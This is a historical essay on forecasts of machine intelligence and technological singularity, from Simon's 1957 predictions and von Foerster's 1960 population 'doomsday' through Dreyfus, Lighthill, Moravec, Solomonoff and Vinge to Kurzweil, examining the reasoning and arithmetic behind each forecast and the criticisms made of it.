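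1. A digital computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules exclude it.
2. A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

Simon added, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people had worked on.

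He based the forecasts on existing programs and the speed of research, and he warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples. The main one was the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had written to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Trying every possible chain of deductions would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps without guaranteeing a solution. It worked backwards from each theorem, looking for a proven result that implied it, and proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers gave it. Other programs of 1957 played a fair game of draughts, designed small electric motors, and composed music by the rules of Palestrina's counterpoint.

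Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, found a difference, and searched for an operation that would reduce it. It could solve puzzles such as missionaries and cannibals, in which three of each have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon extended his forecasts from particular feats to work in general, predicting that machines would be capable, "within twenty years", of doing any work that a man can do. Two years later, in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence.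 Simon's deadline fell in 1985, and Minsky's sometime in the 1990s. The programs available to both men as evidence solved small problems with exact rules.

Some of their colleagues were more cautious. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work as partners. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves until 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

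### Infinity on a Friday

The period's only forecast of a mathematical singularity was about human population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois and published the result in *Science*.

They started from the standard equation for a population N:

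dN/dt = a·N

Here a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. That assumption gives a logistic curve, which had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people were different because they communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate have to compete with one another. Creatures that can will form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, so a should rise with N. They tried the form

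a = a0·N^(1/k)

This turns the first equation into the hyperbolic case, with N raised to the power 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

and N becomes infinite at the date t0, which they named doomsday.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit gave t0 = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990. Because k is close to 1, the growth rate was almost proportional to the number of people alive, and each doubling took about half of the time left before t0. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average.

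The decimal .87 puts doomsday in mid-November, but the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming a specific Friday was a joke, although the underlying claim was serious. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence available in his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The paper contributed to the dispute over birth control, in which optimists said that technology would always feed a growing population and pessimists predicted famine. Von Foerster and his colleagues sided with the optimists on food, since technology had kept up for about a hundred generations. But they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren, instead of starving, "will be squeezed to death." They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, which would at first mean cutting the average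 family to a little over two children.

Science News's *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared two weeks later. *Science* also received letters of protest. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) takes up eleven pages of the 24 March 1961 issue, together with a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. Biology by itself rules out the last part of the curve. The formula sets annual population growth at 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date. That rate passes 4% in 2002, and hardly any country has sustained more than that from births alone.

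For more than thirty years, however, the formula's values were too low. The table compares its values at the start of each year with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper and doomsday. The formula overtook the population at about that time, and the gap then grew quickly. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives more than a trillion people. Even if the margin of error is used to move doomsday to 2032, with the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 29 billion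 people at the start of 2026.

The population's growth rate fell below what the formula required about twenty years before the total fell noticeably below the forecast. In the late 1960s the population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than the required 1.7%. By the mid-1970s the required rate had risen to 1.9%, and the actual rate had fallen to about the same level. By 1990 the formula required 2.7%, but the actual rate was about 1.8%.

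Alexander (2019), in *1960*, interprets the old trend as a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. He thinks the slowdown of population growth in the 1960s cancelled a singularity that had been on its way. The loop broke because people with better technology began to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. Alexander adds that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers, so that growth in their number would no longer depend on population growth.

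Von Foerster's forecast is useful for judging later ones because its data were good by the standards of the subject. The series covered nearly two thousand years, the fit was close, and the formula came with a plausible mechanism. But neither this evidence nor a better fit to the same 24 points could have shown that the mechanism was about to stop working.

### Price and the growth of science

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, studied another long-run growth curve and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he collected counts of journals, papers and scientists, and found that most had doubled every ten to fifteen years since the seventeenth century. Doubling every fifteen years for three centuries produces a millionfold increase. The same rate explains a remark popular at the time, that most of the scientists who had ever lived were still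 alive. If a career lasts 45 years, the number of scientists doubles three times during it, and seven of every eight scientists who have ever lived are still alive.

Price argued that this could not continue. Another century or so at the old rate would bring a further hundredfold increase, by which point there would be more scientists than people, and they would cost more money than there was. Growth had to slow and follow a logistic curve, and he suspected that science had already passed the curve's midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

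The arithmetic proves that growth in the number of scientists has a ceiling, but it dates the slowdown only roughly. Price seems to have placed it too early, since the number of published papers kept growing exponentially for decades, partly because more countries took up research. His ceiling also depends on the researchers being people. An ultraintelligent machine of the kind Good described would remove the limit on their number, but money would still be a limit because machines also need materials and power.

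### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the forecasts. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the research Newell and Simon were leading. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared their ten-year predictions with the results so far, two years before the deadline.

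In chess, the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. The three published no detailed account of it after 1958, and Simon later announced a program for "highly creative" endgames without stressing that it considered only lines in which every move gave check. In mathematics, the admired result was the proof about isosceles triangles that Good liked. Dreyfus traced that proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the program that produced it, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

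Machine translation had also progressed quickly at first and then stalled. Programmers soon had a mechanical dictionary that replaced one word with another, and five American government agencies then spent about $16 million on the rest of the problem. Ten years later, no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. Dreyfus quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation and given up hope of it. Bar-Hillel said researchers had quickly solved many problems without noticing that these were the easy ones.

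Dreyfus's most lasting argument was against defining progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had used that definition in a collection of AI papers they edited. By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Climbing brings the man nearer the moon, but a taller tree will not get him there. Similarly, a program that solves an easy version of a problem may use a method that cannot be extended to the hard version. Dreyfus later used the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of counting such a success as progress towards the final goal, and he credited the idea to Bar-Hillel.

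Feigenbaum and Feldman thought of intelligence as a continuum, with programs at the low end and people further along, and pointed out that nobody had produced any evidence or proof of an insurmountable hurdle between the two. Dreyfus answered that the continuum was itself an assumption, and that the stalled programs were evidence against it. Neither side could settle the matter from the programs of 1965, because nobody knew how far heuristic search could go.

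Dreyfus therefore tried to show that there was a limit, arguing that people use three kinds of information processing that a digital computer cannot reproduce. The first is awareness at the fringe of consciousness. A chess player notices at once that a rook is undefended, without checking the pieces one by one, and only then starts to count out moves and replies. The second is telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. The third is tolerating ambiguity, which a computer of the time could not do. The meaning of a word depends on its sentence, and the meaning of the sentence depends on its words, so a program that must fix each meaning exactly before it can fix the next will go round in a circle. Dreyfus expected further success in areas with simple, complete rules, but very little in ordinary language or the recognition of varied patterns.

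Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a book-length reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Its chapter "Liars?" addresses the charge that Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. Concealment is hard to believe, because Dreyfus had cited a 1962 paper in which Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs were unsolved. The reply also discusses the remarks about isosceles triangles. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt, in a game arranged by MIT researchers.

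The game proved him wrong about the state of chess programs. It did not affect the tree-climbing argument, because beating an amateur could be another early success that led no further. The deadline for a computer to become world champion passed the same year.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's work on AI, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field. Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) consists of his survey and the replies to it.

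Lighthill approved of research on automating particular tasks and of computer models of the brain and the mind. He rejected work on general-purpose robots and problem solvers, which was supposed to join the other two areas into one science. He wrote that researchers had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, but no part of it had produced the effect they promised. He singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause. If a program has n choices at each step and looks r steps ahead, there are n^r possible sequences.

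Suppose, for example, that a chess player has 30 legal moves in a typical position and a computer examines a million sequences a second.

| Moves ahead, counting both sides | Sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | under a second |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could look only two chess moves further ahead in the same time, one for each player. Lighthill therefore thought that faster machines would not make general methods work. The successful programs worked because programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. The best chess programs played like an experienced club amateur, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written the rules for evaluating a position.

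Lighthill also doubted newer forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing earlier predictions with the results before believing these. He thought nobody should expect the twentieth century to produce general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and he said most people who had studied the work agreed.

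Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to avoid searching every path. He argued that the failure of the wilder forecasts did not affect the value of the researchers' findings, and that it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of human evolution in twenty-five years. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, but said nobody could prove it impossible. He called Lighthill's doubts about large bodies of knowledge almost an act of faith. In June 1973 Lighthill defended his position in a televised debate against three researchers, including John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. British funders had nonetheless lost confidence in AI, and they did not regain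 it for almost a decade.

### What later programs overcame

Chess programmers dealt with the explosion through more efficient search and faster hardware. A search method already in use in the 1960s drops a line of play as soon as it is certain that the opponent would avoid it, and still finds the same best move as a full search. In the most favourable case, it reduces the 590 trillion sequences in the table to about 49 million, which take less than a minute to examine. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead. IBM's Deep Blue, which used both this method and faster hardware, examined some 200 million positions a second. It defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

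Deep Blue still relied on human experts to tell it what a good position looks like, as Lighthill would have expected. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind published in 2017, learned to judge Go positions without human experts. It started with the rules and trained a neural network by playing against itself, in effect making its own heuristics. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four areas in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He judged that neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving.

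These results refute Dreyfus's claim that digital computers could not do such things, since the networks run on digital computers. They weaken his criticism of the methods of 1965 less, because the networks do not apply explicit rules one after another, and they pick up meaning from context without first fixing the meaning of each word. Dreyfus had quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and had assumed that such a machine would need a different kind of hardware.

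The tree-climbing argument does not depend on any particular kind of machine, so no new program can refute it. It applies whenever a forecaster treats success on present tasks as a known share of the distance to the goal. Simon and Newell had no measure of that distance, so they could not tell from the proof of 38 theorems out of 52 whether a chess championship was ten years away or forty.

Pessimists had no such measure either. A few years of poor results could not show that general machine intelligence was impossible. Lighthill's forecast that it would not arrive in the twentieth century held up partly because it went no further than 2000. He considered speculation about later years too uncertain to mention.

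## From hardware estimates to Vinge's Singularity, 1976–1993

The forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s had no measure of how far their programs were from human intelligence. Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University, proposed one in the 1970s. He estimated how many computers would match a brain and used the falling price of electronics to work out when anyone could afford them. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff calculated how quickly progress might become infinite once machines did the research. Vernor Vinge had named the prospect the Singularity in a 1983 magazine column, and he developed the idea in a novel and an essay over the next ten years.

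### A million times too slow

Moravec was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera, and his program needed several minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI researchers lacked computing power more than ideas. He compared them to people trying to design the best possible aeroplane from first principles before they have a good engine.

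Moravec began with vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He estimated that the visual part of the brain is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. At ten images a second, the visual system therefore performs about 10,000 such operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one operation, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s (10,000 × 160). He reduced this to about 100,000, because a clever program might not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

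For the whole brain he used a different measure. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, its computing power in bits a second is

log2(N)/t

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to switch every thousandth of a second. That gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 could process at most 10 million. The ratio between these figures is four million, though Moravec gave it as about a million.

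This measure has a serious fault, because it gives the highest score to a system that changes at random. Moravec later abandoned it. In 1998, when a critic estimated the brain's power from its nerve signals, Moravec replied that the number of switching events is a poor indicator of how much useful computation results.

The price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years because of microprocessors, then the usual tenfold in the five years after. He reckoned that $1,000 in 1976 bought a computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. By 1986, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such computers, and human equivalence would be within reach. At the old rate, the same thousandfold fall would have taken until 1991.

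### From the retina to a date

Moravec revised the estimate twice. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He put the retina's work at a billion operations a second and scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the brain, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

The calculation appears in full in a later version. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions a second, and took these steps:

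1. The retina reports edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a motion at one point.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

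The method has an advantage over counting neurons or signals because it compares a piece of nerve tissue with a program that does the same job, which does not require knowing how the tissue works. When Paul Hughes, a commentator on the paper, objected that structures inside each neuron might do extra computing, Moravec could reply that the retina's output already includes their contribution. The last step is the weak one, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina.

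Moravec thought chess supported his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue's special chips did work equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and the machine played at about Garry Kasparov's level. He wrote that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so if his estimate had been ten times higher, he could have supposed a three-hundredth instead.

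Moravec estimated a date by extending the trend in computing power per dollar, which had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. The table shows how the date depends on the two inputs, starting from the 500 MIPS that he said a robotics program could use in 1998.

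| Power needed to match the brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 100 million MIPS | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 1 billion MIPS | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate is 3.3 doublings, so it moves the forecast date by only three to seven years. This tolerance for error is the method's main attraction, since nobody knows the brain's power to within a factor of ten. The doubling time matters more. If the estimate stays at 100 million MIPS, lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 24 months delays the forecast date by 17 years.

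Larger errors in the brain estimate are possible too. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the overview of Singularity models, pointed out in a comment on the paper that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio would lower Moravec's figure to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg took it to mean that the figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. His own estimate, from the number of signals passing between groups of neurons, was 10 billion MIPS. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 10,000, an increase that takes 13 years if computing power doubles every 12 months and 20 years if it doubles every 18.

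Moravec's own dates moved much further than that.

| Forecast made | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 1 trillion | $1 million | 1986 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | before 2030 |

At the 1976 rate of tenfold every five years, the hundredfold rise in the brain estimate explains about ten years of the delay, and the switch from a $1 million machine to a $1,000 one explains another fifteen. Much of the rest comes from Moravec's starting price. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, and in 1976 he thought that $1,000 bought nearly as much. In the 1998 paper, he gave 1990 as the year when it did.

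### Hardware without software

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), an essay for general readers that he revised in 1978, Moravec acknowledged that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. To get from hardware to thinking machines, he assumed that "software development keeps pace". He expected powerful computers to help people write the programs, and he thought the resulting machines would then engineer their own successors, much as Good had argued.

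Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. An unsigned reply to the first paper, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in a file under McCarthy's initials. It warns that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. It also proposes a test. On Moravec's figures, one PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to a single image in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only speed, he should have been able to show a computer slowly understanding one picture.

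The test is fair and shows that Moravec did not have the program. He gave a partial answer in the 1978 essay by explaining why slow machines prevent people from writing such programs. To see the effect of a change to his vision program, he often had to run it on tens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so each trial would have taken days or weeks. On this view, faster hardware matters more for the thousands of failed attempts that come before a finished program than for running it.

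By 1998 he also had historical evidence. Computers had become 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, but AI researchers had worked throughout with about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank as computer prices fell. He argued that the field had therefore "marked time" for thirty years, and that its poor results were no guide to the next thirty. Programs improved once researchers had more computing power. At about 10 MIPS, they could read most printed text with the help of hand-made rules for the shapes of letters, and above 100 MIPS they learned unusual typefaces from examples.

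The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this evidence was representative. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) observed that Moravec's examples (chess, speech, handwriting and images) came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided because they knew computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines would not supply that knowledge. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest, as his argument seemed to imply.

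Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If their employers kept only one-eighth of them and gave each eight times the power, the hardware would be sufficient in year 17. With ten researchers and ten supercomputers, it would be sufficient in year 14, but he did not think ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, because he treated the number of experiments as a separate requirement that cheap hardware alone does not meet.

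In a related criticism, Włodzisław Duch, a Polish neural network researcher, wrote that speed was necessary but so was the right structure. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had promised machines that could make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and little had come of it. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than his colleagues believed. He argued that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and AI researchers had been working with machines he thought were a hundred million times too weak. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but called the same claim "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

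Moravec's claims about perception were well supported, because his calculation applies directly to it. His date, however, is for hardware, and he gave only a general reason to think that the software would follow closely. He argued that evolution had found intelligence by trial and error in no more than about 10^18 lives, and that engineers could search more efficiently and copy some of its solutions. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated hardware and software as separate questions and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Ray Kurzweil would also base his dates on hardware trends.

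### Solomonoff's infinity point

Moravec's calculation goes only as far as the point where machines match people. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff asked how fast progress would be after that. He had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI got its name, and in 1960 he had invented algorithmic probability, a general theory of prediction. Grace Solomonoff tells his life story in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026).

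His essay sets out a series of milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines with capacities well beyond those of one person. He thought the general theory might take 1 to 50 years and that machines able to improve themselves would follow 5 to 10 years later, which puts them between 1991 and 2045.

The part of the essay that later writers remember is the "infinity point". Suppose that a community of machines does research as well as people do, and takes four years to double its own speed. It then works twice as fast, so it completes the next doubling in two years, the one after that in one year, and so on. The total time is

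4 + 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4/(1 − 1/2) = 8 years

After eight years, both the number of doublings and the speed would be infinite. This is the hyperbolic curve with p = 2, almost the same curve that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted to human population, with machines in place of people. Most of the growth would come at the very end. The first ten doublings, which multiply the speed by 1,024, would take all but the last three days of the eight years. The twentieth doubling would have to take about four minutes.

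The result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of research. If the easy improvements come first, each doubling will need more than the last. Let w be the ratio of the work for one doubling to the work for the previous one. Researchers who are twice as fast then finish each doubling in w/2 times as long as the previous one took, and the total becomes 4/(1 − w/2) years.

| Work for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time to the infinity point |
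|---|---|
| the same | 8 years |
| 1.5 times | 16 years |
| 1.8 times | 40 years |
| 2 times | never |

When each doubling needs twice the work, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes four years and the growth is exponential. The growth in Solomonoff's series therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, which mathematics cannot determine.

The series also assumes that the generation time can shrink towards zero. If each doubling needs new chips, and a factory takes at least a month to make them, the machines would reach that limit after 7.9 years, at 64 times their original speed. They would then double in speed every month at most, becoming up to 4,096 times faster each year for as long as the pattern held. The eight years begin when machines can do the research, and by his own estimates that date was uncertain by half a century.

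### The story that nobody can write

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came to the subject through fiction. Early in his career he tried to publish a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell, who had himself written about machines that outlast humanity, rejected it with the note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The problem was that an author can't invent the thoughts of a much more intelligent character.

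In January 1983 Vinge predicted in an opinion column for the science magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He wrote that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought that this prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because a writer who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war that held back progress. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge described the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

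Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids portraying a superhuman mind by describing only the approach to the Singularity and the empty planet afterwards. A few hundred people have travelled into the distant future inside fields that stop time. They emerge to find that everyone else disappeared in the twenty-third century, and they can't agree on whether humanity died or turned into something greater. The travellers who left latest own the most powerful machines and remember the fastest progress, but none of them saw what happened.

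### The forecast of 1993

Vinge gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA sponsored in Ohio. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
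- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend directly on better hardware, and Vinge thought the fourth did so indirectly. He therefore based his date largely on the hardware trend, citing *Mind Children*. AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years, so he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

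Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own forecast covers almost the same period. He allowed very little time for developing the software, so the objections to Moravec's forecast also apply to his.

Vinge expected the change to be sudden, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. People can test variations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such tests much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals.

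Vinge also listed signs he expected as the event approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, until only a small elite did truly productive work and the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would spread faster, and radical ones would quickly become commonplace. Writers and artists in other fields would run into the problem that science-fiction writers already had. The final step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it. Most of these signs are hard to use as a test, because automation and faster communication could continue for a century without leading to superhuman minds.

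Vinge was more specific about what would happen if the Singularity never came. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which would have made the brain up to ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the day. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would look like a golden age, with very powerful devices, but it would also be the end of progress. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another version of the essay, he called it "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

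The levelling off does most of the work in this scenario. A gap of ten billion is 33 doublings, which would take about fifty years at one every 18 months, so the minority's figure by itself only postpones the event to the 2040s. Vinge needed the further claim that human engineers could not keep the trend going for that long without help from intelligent machines. He returned to the subject in 2007 with a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

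### How much a greater mind would hide

Vinge sometimes stated the unpredictability claim in its strongest form. According to Elon University, he told the writer Kevin Kelly that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet his own essay discusses what lies beyond that point, predicting that the human era will end and considering whether people would survive.

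In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) tried to find out what Vinge's claim meant. He invited 34 people to comment on it, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and anyone could then join two weeks of debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) argued that people might draw simple and correct conclusions about superhuman minds even if they could not follow those minds' thoughts. He was answering the popular argument that people have no more hope of understanding a superhuman mind than an insect has of understanding a city. Finney replied that insects do in effect have simple models of human behaviour, which cover the few things that matter to them, and that many species live successfully at our expense. A cockroach that runs when the light goes on does not know what a kitchen is for, but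 it predicts human behaviour well enough to survive.

Campbell's objection to Vinge's story has the same limit. An author can't write out a proof that no human could find, but can easily write that the character found it and describe what happened next. A weak chess player can likewise predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves. Greater intelligence makes the method harder to predict but the outcome easier, if the observer knows the aim.

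The outcome can still be unpredictable if the observer does not know what the superhuman mind wants, or if several such minds have conflicting aims. Not knowing a mind's aims is just as much of a problem when its intelligence is ordinary, although a more powerful mind can do more to achieve them. When several minds conflict, knowing what each wants does not show which will win. Some things remain knowable in both cases, because any mind must obey the laws of physics and work with limited energy and materials.

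In the debate, Vinge settled for his milder statement that progress would be harder to understand. He added that his claim did not specify or restrict what the world would be like afterwards, and that he enjoyed speculating about it. He also accepted that the barrier depends on the observer, because a person who became more than human would see a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it. But he kept the stronger word because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human, and thought that people's natural flexibility would not be enough to cope with it.

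Hanson found little to object to in this milder statement. He then turned to the timing, since a claim about how strange the future will be does not show that it will arrive soon. He read Vinge as saying that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors that produce it, whether neurons or chips. That claim needs a measure of progress, such as the growth of the world economy. Even if it is true, it does not give a date until someone shows how much progress accelerates when processors speed up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agreed with Vinge, told Hanson that the idea was still too abstract to debate and needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge.

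## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the date 2045

Ray Kurzweil published the kind of model Yudkowsky wanted, with equations, data and dates. He had begun studying technology trends for his business, which made machines that read print and recognized speech. In *celebrating*, a collection of older essays, Kurzweil (2020) explains that most inventors fail because the market and the supporting technology are not ready when they finish, so he tried to predict what computers would be able to do several years ahead.

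Kurzweil set out most of his forecast in four works. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gave the equations behind the trend. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date of the Singularity at 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

### Tools, money and changes of method

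The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolution and technology speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. In the 1999 book's version of the law, the time between important events shrinks as order grows exponentially. He defines order as how well information fits a purpose, which in biology is survival.

The mechanism has two feedback loops. In the first, computers help engineers design better computers. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, computers worked out many details of the next generation's design. In the second loop, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper and more useful, and that spending pays for further improvement. Kurzweil argues that better tools alone would give exponential growth, and that the extra money makes the growth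 rate itself rise.

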